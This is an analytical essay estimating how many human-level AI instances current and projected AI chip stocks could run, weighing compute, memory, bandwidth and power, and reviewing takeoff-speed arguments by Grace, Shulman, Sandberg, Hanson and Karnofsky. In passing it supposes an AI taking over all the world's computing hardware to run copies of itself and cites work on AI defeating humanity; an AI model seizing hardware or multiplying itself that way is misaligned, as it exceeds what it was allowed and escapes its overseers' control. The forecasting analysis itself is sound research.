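Dividing the stock by the five values of B gives the number of instances that could run at once at human speed. The table shows the results at peak speed (u = 1) and at 30 per cent of peak (u = 0.3), which is close to the 28 per cent in the Llama 3 example.

| B (FLOP/s) | End of 2025, 20 million H100e, u = 1 | End of 2025, u = 0.3 | End of 2026 (projection), 50 million H100e, u = 1 | End of 2026 (projection), u = 0.3 |
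|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion | 600 million | 5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 10^14 | 200 million | 60 million | 500 million | 150 million |
| 10^15 | 20 million | 6 million | 50 million | 15 million |
| 10^17 | 200,000 | 60,000 | 500,000 | 150,000 |
| 10^21 | 20 | 6 | 50 | 15 |

At the central value of B, the projected world stock of AI chips could run 15 million instances, equal to about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. At the lowest value, it could run nearly one instance for every five people alive. At the highest, it could run so few that the same number of people could meet in one room.

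An instance can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each instance works as many hours as 4.2 employees. Fifteen million instances would therefore work as many hours as 63 million full-time employees. This conversion doesn't account for how much the instances would get done per hour.

The largest data center that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100e. At u = 0.3, it could run 450,000 instances if B is 10^15, or 4,500 if B is 10^17. If B is 10^21, it couldn't run even one at full speed, because it would simulate less than half a second of thought each second.

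The same arithmetic gives the chip cost of each instance. At B = 10^15 and u = 0.3, an instance occupies 3.3 H100e. A B300 costs about $17,000 per H100e, so the chips for one instance would cost about $57,000. They would cost about $570 at B = 10^13 and $5.7 million at B = 10^17. Servers, buildings and networks would cost extra. If the true cost were near $57,000, an instance that could do a skilled person's job would probably pay for its chips within a year or two, and companies would have a strong reason to move chips to the new system from less profitable uses. Few jobs would justify spending $5.7 million.

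"Brain-efficient" refers to the amount of computation, not energy. The chips in Epoch AI's January total draw more than 10 gigawatts at full power, or about 670 watts per H100e, and a whole data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. An instance that occupied 3.3 H100e would therefore use about 4,400 watts. The brain uses about 20 watts, so today's hardware would use around 220 times as much power as the brain, even with an algorithm that needed no more operations.

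### Which uncertainty matters

The table's rows differ far more than its columns. The effect of each input is easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where the formula for N becomes a sum:

log N = log u + log S − log B

If the errors in the three inputs are independent, their variances (a standard measure of spread) add up to the variance of log N. For ranges of the same shape, variance is proportional to the square of the width, so a range twice as wide contributes four times as much.

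Carlsmith's overall range for B, from 10^13 to 10^17, spans four orders of magnitude. A factor of 1.5 either way in the stock spans only 0.35. The squares of these widths are 16 and 0.12, so B accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variance from these two inputs. The next table also allows for uncertainty in u, which could plausibly be half or twice the assumed 0.3.

| Input | Range | Width (orders of magnitude) | Share of variance in log N |
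|---|---|---|---|
| B, computing per brain-equivalent | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 4 | 97% |
| u, share of peak speed | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 2% |
| S, compute stock | factor of 1.5 either way | 0.35 | 1% |

More accurate chip counts would therefore hardly improve the answer. With the projected stock and u = 0.3, the range for B alone puts N between 150,000 and 1.5 billion. Treating all three ranges as 90 per cent intervals gives a combined interval of about 140,000 to 1.6 billion. The stock would have to be uncertain by a factor of a hundred in each direction to add as much uncertainty as B does. Even if neuroscientists narrowed the range for B to a single order of magnitude, B would still account for about two-thirds of the variance.

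The range from 10^13 to 10^17 also leaves out more extreme possible values of B, which extend down to 10^12 or less and up to more than 10^21. Including them would further raise the brain's share of the variance.

With a range this wide, an average of N would be misleading. If every order of magnitude between 10^13 and 10^17 is equally likely to contain B, the median of N is 15 million, but the average is about 160 million, more than ten times higher, because the few very low values of B produce enormous counts.

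N also grows with the stock of chips. If the stock grows 3.3 times a year, N would increase tenfold every 1.9 years. At the newer rate of 2.5 times a year, that would take about 2.5 years. The low and high values of B differ by four orders of magnitude, or about ten years of growth at the newer rate. If B is 10^17, the stock would have to keep growing at that rate until late 2036 to run as many instances as today's stock could run at B = 10^13.

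Such growth may not last that long. The computing power a dollar buys has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023, and the largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Multiplying these rates gives almost exactly the 2.5-fold growth in sales. Spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 per cent of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep rising rapidly after 2026. If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving at the same pace, growth in the stock would slow toward 1.5 times a year, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years.

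### Two earlier estimates

A decade ago, the same calculation gave a very different answer. In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, written for AI Impacts, Grace (2016) asked what would happen if an AI took over all the world's computing hardware and used it to run more AIs. Grace put that hardware at between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Published estimates for the brain ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. Dividing the hardware by the median gives 200 to 1,500 brains, which Grace rounded to "about a hundred or a thousand".

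Grace compared this to the number of people a company like Facebook could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year. That many workers would be a remarkable addition to the world's workforce but would not overwhelm everything else. With the lowest estimate of the compute needed to match a brain, the count was still less than a hundred million, or about 1 per cent of the world's population. In the projections Grace considered most plausible, the count did not reach the world's population even after fifty years.

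In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) gives a much larger figure, expecting that when human-level AI arrives, there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed. Byrnes gives no calculation for this figure but says that one consumer gaming GPU would probably be enough for each AI, which is consistent with Byrnes's earlier upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s. With this value of B, the stock at the end of 2025 could run 200 million instances at full peak speed, or 60 million at u = 0.3.

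The next table shows the effects of the hardware and the brain estimate separately. It uses u = 1 throughout because Grace did not adjust for chips running below their peak.

| Hardware | B = 10^14 (Byrnes) | B = 10^15 (central value) | B = 10^18 (Grace's median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the world's computers in 2016, 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 2 million to 15 million | 200,000 to 1.5 million | 200 to 1,500 |
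| AI chips at the end of 2025, 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s | 200 million | 20 million | 20,000 |
| AI chips at the end of 2026 (projection), 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s | 500 million | 50 million | 50,000 |

Grace and Byrnes get different counts mainly because they use different estimates of the brain's computing power. Replacing Grace's 10^18 with Byrnes's 10^14 multiplies the count by 10,000, while replacing the hardware of 2016 with the AI chips of 2025 multiplies it by 13 to 100. Grace's count would already have been in the millions in 2016 if she had used Byrnes's estimate. Under her own estimate, all the AI chips at the end of 2025 could run only about 20,000 instances, which is fewer than the number of people many large companies employ.

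A median of published estimates isn't a good value for B as defined here, because it is raised by estimates for emulating a brain, which B doesn't require. The upper end of Grace's range, 10^25, equals Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for an emulation that includes the cells' metabolism. Grace called the exercise "very sketchy and probably inaccurate" but preferred a sketchy projection to none.

Grace's hardware projections missed as well, in the other direction. By default, Grace assumed that the world's computing power would grow 25 per cent a year, which would have brought it to between 2 × 10^21 and 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s by 2026. AI chips alone had passed the top of that range by the end of 2025. Part of the gap is because AI chips gain speed by using less precise numbers than general-purpose computers, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. Grace also tried growth of 86 per cent a year,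 the highest rate known for similar hardware, but did not think it could plausibly persist. That rate would have produced at least 10^23 FLOP/s by 2026, about twice the projected stock of AI chips.

Byrnes's number, by contrast, may be too low on the essay's own assumptions. Byrnes suggests that human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but the chips of 2026 could already run 150 million to 500 million instances at 10^14 FLOP/s each. If the stock grew by only 50 per cent a year from the end of 2026, then by the end of 2030, the early end of that forecast, it would be five times as large and could run 760 million to 2.5 billion instances.

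## Would memory and data movement allow that many?

The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 are fast enough to run about 6 million human-level AIs, but their memory could hold only about 16,000 if every copy needed its own store of one byte per synapse. The higher figure is still possible if copies can share one store, or if a person's knowledge takes up much less than one byte per synapse.

### Why peak speed can mislead

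A chip's arithmetic units can't use a weight until it arrives from memory. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and reads about 3.35 terabytes (TB, trillion bytes) per second, but can do 10^15 operations per second. Unless a program does about 300 operations with each byte it reads, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time. The brain avoids this problem because a synapse stores its weight where the weight acts on a signal. Computer scientists call the separation of memory from arithmetic the von Neumann bottleneck.

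Faster memory exists, but it takes up too much space. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes SRAM as extremely fast but able to store little in a given area, and ordinary computer memory as cheap and dense but slow. Most AI chips use a compromise called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor.

Llama 3 70B, the language model in the earlier example, shows how much reading speed matters. At one byte per weight, it occupies 70 GB. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read all 70 GB but does only two operations with each weight. An H100 can read the whole model 48 times per second, so the user would get at most 48 tokens per second, and the chip would run at less than 1 per cent of its peak computing speed.

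Engineers get around this with batching, in which the chip reads each weight once and applies it to many users' requests before moving on to the next. With 50 users at 40 tokens per second each, the chip still reads the model 40 times per second, but it produces 2,000 tokens per second and reaches 28 per cent of its peak. Without batching, each chip would run one instance instead of 50, so the cluster of 24,000 H100s would run 24,000 instances instead of 1.2 million, and u would be about 0.006 instead of 0.28.

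Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes the same pattern in tests of commercial hardware, where output per GPU is highest when a chip serves many clients at once. Batching is one of the main reasons today's language models are cheap to run in large numbers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. Memory limits the size of a batch, though, because each user's conversation takes up some of it.

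### Storage and bandwidth for one instance

A system with as many weights as the brain has synapses would be far larger than Llama. If the brain has 10^14 synapses, the weights would take up 100 TB at one byte each, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. Twenty million H100s could hold 16,000 such sets of weights, or 1,600 if the brain has 10^15 synapses.

One byte per synapse may be too little. A program that stores only the connections that exist must also record which neuron each connection leads to. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits, or about five more bytes per synapse, unless the connections follow patterns that the program can describe more briefly.

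A computer engineer who works on chips for running AI made a similar calculation in the comments under Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. The engineer assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. On those assumptions, 17 H100s would be fast enough at peak speed, but the weights would take up 68 TB. Storing them would take about 960 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, which would cost $24 million in total. The engineer later accepted that an AI probably wouldn't need that much memory, and suggested dividing the AI into specialized networks that a chip could load as needed for each task.

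Bandwidth is a less severe limit than storage, because a program needs to read a synapse's weight only when a spike arrives. In the middle of Carlsmith's ranges, about 10^14 spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second. At one byte per spike, an instance has to read 10^14 bytes per second, which takes about 30 H100s, so the chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 670,000 instances. Bandwidth is a tighter limit than arithmetic here because, at the central value of B, an instance does only ten operations per spike, while an H100 can do 300 for each byte it reads. Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second would put the count between 67,000 and 6.7 million.

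The figure of 670,000 also assumes that instances share storage. Thirty H100s hold only 2.4 TB, so 100 TB of weights would have to be spread over at least 1,250 chips, shared by about 40 instances. Traffic between the chips might be manageable, because Christiano estimates that the brain moves only about 10^9 bytes per second over long distances. A program that kept neighboring neurons on the same chip would therefore need to send little data to other chips.

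The table compares these limits with the count from arithmetic alone. The last two rows use Byrnes's estimates of how much a person knows. For any one set of assumptions, the limit is the lowest count that applies.

| Requirement for one instance | H100s per instance | End of 2025, 20 million H100e | End of 2026 (projection), 50 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: 10^15 FLOP/s at u = 0.3 | 3.3 | 6 million | 15 million |
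| Bandwidth: 10^14 bytes per second | 30 | 670,000 | 1.7 million |
| Storage: its own 100 TB | 1,250 | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| Storage: its own 100 GB | 1.25 | 16 million | 40 million |
| Storage: its own 12.5 GB | 0.16 | 130 million | 320 million |

An H100e is a unit of arithmetic speed, but these counts are calculated as if each one came with the memory of an H100. The H200, for example, counts as one H100e because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but it has 76 per cent more memory, by Epoch AI's figures. A B300 has 288 GB of memory, or about 115 GB per H100e.

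The approximation is good for bandwidth. Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 could together read 70 million TB per second. Dividing this by 10^14 bytes per second gives 700,000 instances, almost the same as the count in the table.

Storage figures are rougher. If the chips sold by the end of 2025 average 100 GB per H100e, they hold 2 exabytes (2 × 10^18 bytes), enough for 20,000 instances at 100 TB each. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) reports a projection that cloud companies could use 3 exabytes of high-speed memory by 2026. If that figure covers only memory added during the year, the total would be about 5 exabytes, enough for 50,000 instances. Better memory data would therefore change the storage count much less than switching from 100 TB to 100 GB per instance would.

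Memory affects how fast the count grows. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an Epoch AI index that compares chips by their memory and their links to other chips as well as by FLOP/s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined this index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown much faster than its computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold. The *Compute Forecast* in *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of AI progress, also accounts for memory, using memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed to estimate how much hardware AI research agents need.

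Owners of existing chips couldn't quickly add more fast memory, because manufacturers build HBM into the same package as the processor. New supply was also tight. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies memory as the bottleneck in AI chip production in 2025, and AI chips used more than 90 per cent of that year's HBM.

### How much does a person know?

The storage problem largely disappears if Byrnes is right about how much people learn. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 GB. That is a thousandth of a bit per synapse, and one H100 could hold six copies of it.

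Byrnes compared the brain with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion weights. He guessed that engineers could compress GPT-3 to about 100 GB, and that it would still contain a hundred times more information about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on than any person knows. A person's share would then be about 1 GB, or 10^10 bits. Byrnes thinks at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores such knowledge, so he multiplied by ten to get about 10 GB for the whole cortex. As a check, he calculated that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB, and even this rate seemed high to him.

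Byrnes suggests that the brain uses 100 trillion synapses to store so little because synapses also do calculations. A piece of knowledge used in a thousand calculations may therefore need a thousand synapses. For instance, in the part of the cortex that first processes images, hundreds of thousands of small patches probably each have to learn to detect edges, whereas an artificial network can apply one set of edge-detecting weights everywhere in the picture.

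He also thought bandwidth would be sufficient. An RTX 4090 reads 10^12 bytes per second, so it could read 10 GB of knowledge a hundred times a second. People don't seem to search everything they know each time they think, since they often need a hint before they remember something. If most knowledge is unused at any moment, a computer could keep much of it in slower, cheaper memory.

The weakest number in this argument is the guess that GPT-3 holds a hundred times more knowledge than a person. If it holds only ten times more, the same calculation gives 125 GB. One commenter objected that Byrnes was assuming his conclusion, because nobody knew whether a language model from 2022 contained everything needed for human-level language. The alignment researcher Jacob Cannell, who read a draft, also found the hundredfold ratio implausible, since people are more capable than GPT-3. Byrnes replied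 that people's main advantage is working out how to do unfamiliar things, which he attributes to how the brain learns rather than how much it stores.

In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections to the post. The first came after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone might take up 3 GB with good compression, and possibly much more. He now doubted the 10 GB figure and felt more comfortable with an upper limit of 100 GB.

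His second correction, which has larger implications, is that a system can need much more space to learn than to store what it ends up learning. Byrnes suggested that a learner has to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, most of them wrong, in case evidence gradually builds up for one. This would explain why engineers often get better results by training a large network and then shrinking it than by training a small one. A finished AI might therefore fit in 100 GB even if an AI that is still learning needs far more.

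Byrnes still thinks a gaming PC would probably be enough. He expects that updating the unlikely explanations matters for less than 1 per cent of spikes through synapses, and that engineers would find ways around any memory bottleneck. But 100 GB would not fit in the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory, and the card could read 100 GB only ten times per second. The correction matters less for data centers. Even if every instance had its own 100 GB, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could hold 16 million instances, more than their arithmetic units could run at the central value of B.

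### Sparse circuits on dense chips

Another commenter agreed with Byrnes that about 10^14 spikes per second pass through synapses, but argued that a gaming card couldn't process them at close to its advertised speed. GPUs reach that speed only when they multiply large grids of numbers in which nearly every entry is useful. Brain circuits are sparse: each neuron connects to only a small share of the neurons around it, so most entries in such a grid would be zeros.

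A program could include the zeros anyway. The commenter estimated that this would take at least ten grid entries for every real synapse, or 10^15 in total. At 100 updates per second, that would require 10^17 FLOP/s, the full speed of about 1,200 RTX 4090s or 100 H100s.

Or the program could skip the zeros and fetch only the weights it needs, but then memory bandwidth would limit it. At one byte per operation, it would have to read 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 reads a hundredth of that, so the commenter concluded that one instance would need 100 gaming cards. With H100s, the same bandwidth limit means 30 chips per instance. An engineer would choose the method that needs fewer chips, so the objection reduces the count from 6 million to about 670,000, rather than to the 60,000 that B = 10^17 would give.

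Batching can recover most of the loss, but only with very large batches. Suppose that 1 per cent of the synapses carry a spike in any hundredth of a second, and that each copy uses a different, random selection of them. Sharing weights among a hundred copies would cut their total reading by only about a third. With a thousand copies, nearly every weight is in use at every step, so the chips can read all 100 TB a hundred times per second for all the copies at once. That takes about 3,000 H100s, or three per copy, which brings the count back to 6 or 7 million if the arithmetic units can handle such irregular work efficiently.

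Byrnes's main reply was that a program doesn't have to imitate the brain's wiring. For example, the brain may represent an idea with a scattered set of active neurons, while a computer could use a serial number. He also suspects that groups of about a hundred neurons, called minicolumns, work as single units, each of which a programmer could write as one function without simulating individual neurons.

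The commenter thought such shortcuts would require more computation, because the most compact way to store something is rarely the fastest to use. Some neural networks store a three-dimensional scene in very few weights, but the program has to use all of them to work out a single point. A larger data structure with an index can find the same point in a few steps. If the brain's many synapses save computation in this way, an AI with only 12.5 GB of weights might need more than 10^14 FLOP/s.

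Byrnes tested this idea against GPT-3. He assumed that running the model forward and backward once, which takes about 3 × 10^11 operations, is roughly like a person thinking for 0.3 seconds. If the brain does 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of the cortex does comparable work, the brain uses 3 × 10^12 operations on that work in 0.3 seconds, ten times as many as GPT-3. GPT-3, the more compact system, therefore seems to need less computation, the opposite of what the commenter's argument predicts. The commenter replied that GPT-3 really needs about 8 × 10^11 operations, that the brain might use as few as 3 × 10^11, and that GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of times more text than a person does.

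This comparison is weak evidence for either side, because nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 is equivalent to 0.3 seconds of human thought. Today's language models show that a useful system can run on dense arithmetic with far fewer weights than the brain has synapses. It is still unknown whether a system that learned as well as a person could be as compact.

### Copies that keep learning

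Shared storage and batching both require instances to have the same weights. Copies of today's language models usually do, because their weights stay fixed during use and anything new stays in the text of each conversation. A human-level AI may need continual learning, which Byrnes considers essential for real AGI. If each copy learned by changing its own weights, the copies would soon differ.

Giving each instance of Llama 3 70B its own weights would have the same effect as turning off batching. Fifty instances would need 3,500 GB instead of 70 GB, and each would occupy its own chip. For a system with 100 TB of weights, the number of instances would fall from about 6 million, when a thousand or more share each set of weights, to the storage limit of 16,000.

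The loss is much smaller if each copy changes only a few of its weights. Engineers can already adapt a language model by training a small set of additional weights without changing the original ones. If these additions amounted to 1 per cent of Llama's size, each instance would need 0.7 GB of its own, and fifty instances would need 105 GB, including the shared weights. That is too much for an H100 but fits in an H200. In the 100 TB system, changes of 1 per cent would take 1 TB per copy, and the chips sold by the end of 2025 could store about 1.6 million such sets. With changes of 0.1 per cent, they could store about 16 million, and storage would no longer be the tightest limit.

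Byrnes's figure of 100 bits per second suggests that the changes could be small. An instance learning at this rate day and night would add only about 0.4 GB in a year, so a single H100 could store a year's learning for 200 instances. But this is the least space the new knowledge could occupy. Most learning methods for neural networks spread each change over many weights, and a copy might also need the extra room Byrnes described in his second correction.

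Copies could also merge what they learn. Developers already do something similar in training, when many chips process different examples and average the changes each would make to a shared set of weights. If copies of a human-level AI did this every night, they would share most of their weights during the day, and each would gain from the others' experience. Copies that have spent months in different jobs are harder to merge, because changes that help one may damage what another has learned. Owners might keep one set of weights for each profession instead. A profession with a thousand or more instances would still be large enough for efficient batching.

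### Power

A shortage of electricity would not reduce the count in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including power for servers, networks and cooling. That is about 1,500 watts per H100e, so an instance occupying 3.3 H100e would use about 5,000 watts. This is a little more than the earlier figure of 4,400 and about 250 times as much as a brain uses. An instance limited by bandwidth would occupy 30 H100e and use up to 45,000 watts.

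These differences in efficiency are large, but electricity is cheap compared with skilled labor. Byrnes calculated that a computer using a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the same electricity rate, the 5,000-watt instance would cost 50 cents an hour and the 45,000-watt instance $4.50. An instance that occupied 1,250 H100e would use nearly $190 of electricity an hour, but its chips would cost even more. Spread over four years, a price of $17,000 per H100e comes to about 49 cents an hour, compared with 15 cents for electricity.

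The count also covers only chips that companies have already bought. Those in operation already have a power supply, and running a different program on them would not require a larger supply, because Epoch AI's estimate assumes that every chip draws its full rated power. Chips not yet installed in a data center would need one whatever program they ran. Electricity matters more for later growth, since every additional million H100e needs about 1.5 gigawatts.

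## Why would chips that wait for an algorithm make takeoff sudden?

With a compute overhang, the number of human-level AIs can go from zero to millions as soon as the software works. Without one, the number can rise only as fast as factories make chips. In 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg used this difference to argue that a late takeoff is likely to be sudden.

### Hardware last or software last

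In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a common forecast that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060, because computers more powerful than the brain would become cheap within a few decades and the software would follow within two decades after that. Sandberg explained in *Why early singularities are softer* that critics usually attacked the claim about software, because people can have good hardware without knowing how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right and the software came late.

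The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 have a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If developers have the software but the AI needs 10^21 FLOP/s, hardware is scarce. One copy would take up two-thirds of Colossus 2, the largest known data center, and all the chips in the world could run 20 copies. If the AI needs only 10^15 FLOP/s and the software is all that developers lack, the same chips could run 20 million copies as soon as the software is ready. The table assumes that the stock of chips then grows 2.5 times a year and that the software doesn't improve.

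| Time since the first human-level AI | Copies if each needs 10^21 FLOP/s | Copies if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 million |
| 1 year | 50 | 50 million |
| 5 years | 2,000 | 2 billion |

Both counts grow at the same rate, but chip production alone would take about 15 years to turn 20 copies into 20 million. Owners could also run fewer copies at higher speed if the algorithm can be split across many chips. Salamon (2011) pointed out that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware may be good enough to run AIs that think far faster than humans.

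Sandberg pointed to history as evidence that software was the bottleneck. Since 1970, hardware had become a billion times more powerful and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, but AI had improved far less. He concluded that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another. He thought ten thousand people working for one year probably couldn't achieve more than a thousand working for ten.

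The record since then looks different. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) attributes AI progress mainly to growing computing power, and adds that important new algorithms also tend to come from people with access to a lot of it. If that continues, each new level of ability will first appear on a machine near the limit of what its developer can afford, as in the case where hardware comes last.

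Byrnes doubts that this will hold for human-level AI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he points out that researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones. A startup or university group might find a much more efficient method, and would probably try to reach human level with the machines it already had before seeking funding for a giant cluster.

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early takeoff that starts no faster than hardware improves, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg wrote that it looked hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff.

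### The debate over brain emulation

Shulman had made part of this argument two years earlier, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whole brain emulations. Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, expected dozens of groups to try to build one once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He thought the first working emulation would be very expensive, but that its makers would easily reduce the cost by several orders of magnitude by cutting corners before progress became difficult. They would start selling emulations when the price fell well below the wages of some profession. Customers and regulators might take months or years to accept them, and the leading project would be at most about a year ahead of its rivals.

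In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman replied that something else would happen when emulations became cheaper than skilled workers. The project could run copies of its own engineers, so its research would depend on computing hardware instead of on how many experts it could hire. He described this with three quantities. The project's knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the design. Its hardware is h, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as knowledge grows. The growth of knowledge is then

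ds/dt = h × e(s)

Suppose e rises in proportion to s. Knowledge then doubles at regular intervals, and the length of the interval is inversely proportional to the amount of hardware. If a project's own computers would double its knowledge in a year, ten times as much hardware would double it in five weeks, and a hundred times as much in under four days. With the same software, progress could therefore be slow in a project with few chips and explosive in one that could take over a country's server farms, as Shulman expected a government to do.

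Hanson objected that using an emulation for research costs its owner the rent that copy could have earned, however little it costs to run. He added that anyone else with money can pay for research too. Shulman answered that rivals couldn't get as much research for their money while only one project knew the cheap design. He also thought a project could keep such a secret for at least a few months, whereas Hanson expected leaks. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted Hanson's premise, because he didn't see how engineers could make an emulation thousands of times cheaper without understanding how it worked.

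Hanson later considered the order in which the technologies might arrive in *Bad Emulation Advance*, a response to an IBM simulation with 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses that took 500 seconds to simulate 5 seconds of brain activity. Emulation needs computing power, brain scanning and models of how cells work. Hanson hoped that computing power would be ready last, because the first emulations would then be expensive and would take over jobs slowly as costs fell. Scanning, like computing, improves fairly steadily, but if it came last, billions of copies of the first person scanned might fill most jobs before 100 people had been scanned. He worried most about cell modeling coming last, because a sudden insight could then make emulation possible without warning. He therefore considered it bad news that the US military's research agency was funding brain-like chips, because this made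 computing less likely to come last.

Today computing does seem to be ahead. According to the Allen Institute, supercomputers can already run simplified models on the scale of a mammal's brain, but researchers can record at most millions of neurons at once in small animals. The largest complete wiring diagram the institute mentions is of an adult fruit fly's brain. Finding a brain-efficient algorithm doesn't require scanning anyone's brain, but it requires the kind of insight that Hanson thought could arrive suddenly.

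### Can takeoff be late and smooth?

Sandberg's own later work contains many takeoffs that are both. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 possible futures by randomly drawing uncertain quantities, including the level of detail an emulation needs, the future price of computing, the time that scanning and neuroscience would take, and a project budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Emulation arrived when the last of the three technologies was ready, which was hardware in 56 per cent of the futures, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

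Sandberg measured the overhang by how many emulations $1 million could run when the first one worked. When hardware came last, the number was always between a thousandth and one, because the project had just spent between $1 million and $1 billion on a single emulation. When hardware was ready early, the number was most often below 1,000, but it was at least several billion in a quarter of outcomes and at least 10^16 in a tenth. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these extremes, which occurred when the brain turned out to be unexpectedly simple and computers had been improving for decades beyond what emulating it required.

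Arrival tended to be later in futures where hardware came last, the opposite of what the 2010 argument would suggest. In a version of the model with slower, steady growth in computing power, the median arrival date was 2115, hardware usually came last, and the overhang was generally small. These results depend heavily on the inputs. With an older set of computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent of futures and hardware in 32 per cent. Sandberg said that the model largely combined his own guesses.

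The 2010 argument assumed that computers would pass the necessary power fairly early, but the model allows that they might not. The model's emulations typically need to simulate each neuron's electrical activity in detail, which takes far more than 10^15 FLOP/s. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs that much can therefore consistently expect a late and smooth takeoff. For a brain-efficient algorithm, we can calculate Sandberg's measure from 2025 chip prices. At B = 10^15, the chips for one instance cost about $57,000, so $1 million would buy enough for about 18 instances. The same money would buy enough for 1,750 instances at B = 10^13, but less than a fifth of one at B = 10^17. By this standard, hardware is ahead only if B is below about 2 × 10^16.

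Takeoff could also be late and smooth if the software improved gradually. Suppose today's methods could produce human-level AI, but only with far more computing power than anyone has. As the methods improved and machines grew, the requirement would fall until the largest machine could run about one copy. If the requirement kept falling threefold a year while the stock of chips grew 2.5 times, the number of copies would grow 7.5 times a year. Going from 20 copies to 20 million would take about seven years, a slow takeoff. The number of copies would jump sharply only if a single discovery cut the requirement by a large factor. One commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong post about an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, said that many people doubt algorithms improve in such leaps, but was not certain they were right.

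Sandberg's reasons for expecting software to be late are also in tension with his reasons for expecting a sharp takeoff. If ten times as many researchers can't do ten years' work in one, millions of AI researchers would face the same problem. Shulman's equation leaves this out, since it counts a thousand researchers working for a year as equal to one working for a thousand years. Running fewer copies at higher speed would help with the thinking but not with experiments that take a fixed time.

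### Spare capacity after training

Shulman and Sandberg's argument implies that if hardware is the last requirement for human-level AI to be met, the first such AI will have few copies. This follows if running the AI is what demands the most from the hardware. With current methods, training takes far more compute than running a copy, so the training cluster could then run a huge number of copies.

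Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimated how many. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing needed for human-level AI partly from the brain. For an AI built around 2036, he assumed 10^30 FLOP to train it and 10^14 FLOP/s to run it:

10^30 FLOP / 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

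The computing used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and expected the copies to earn money that would pay for more hardware. The number that could run at once depends on how long training took. A cluster that finished training in a year could run about 300 million, while one that finished in three months would have to be four times as large and could run about 1.3 billion.

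All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, running at 30 per cent of peak speed, would need more than five years to finish a training run of that size. Karnofsky's AI would therefore arrive only when hardware allowed, but takeoff could still begin with hundreds of millions of copies. A developer that had spent its whole budget renting the cluster might not be able to afford that many copies at first, but investors would have a strong reason to fund a system that had just been shown to do human work.

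In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects clusters of the size projected for about 2027 to be able to run millions of instances of the model trained on them, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million instances at those speeds would do as much thinking as 10 million to 100 million at human speed.

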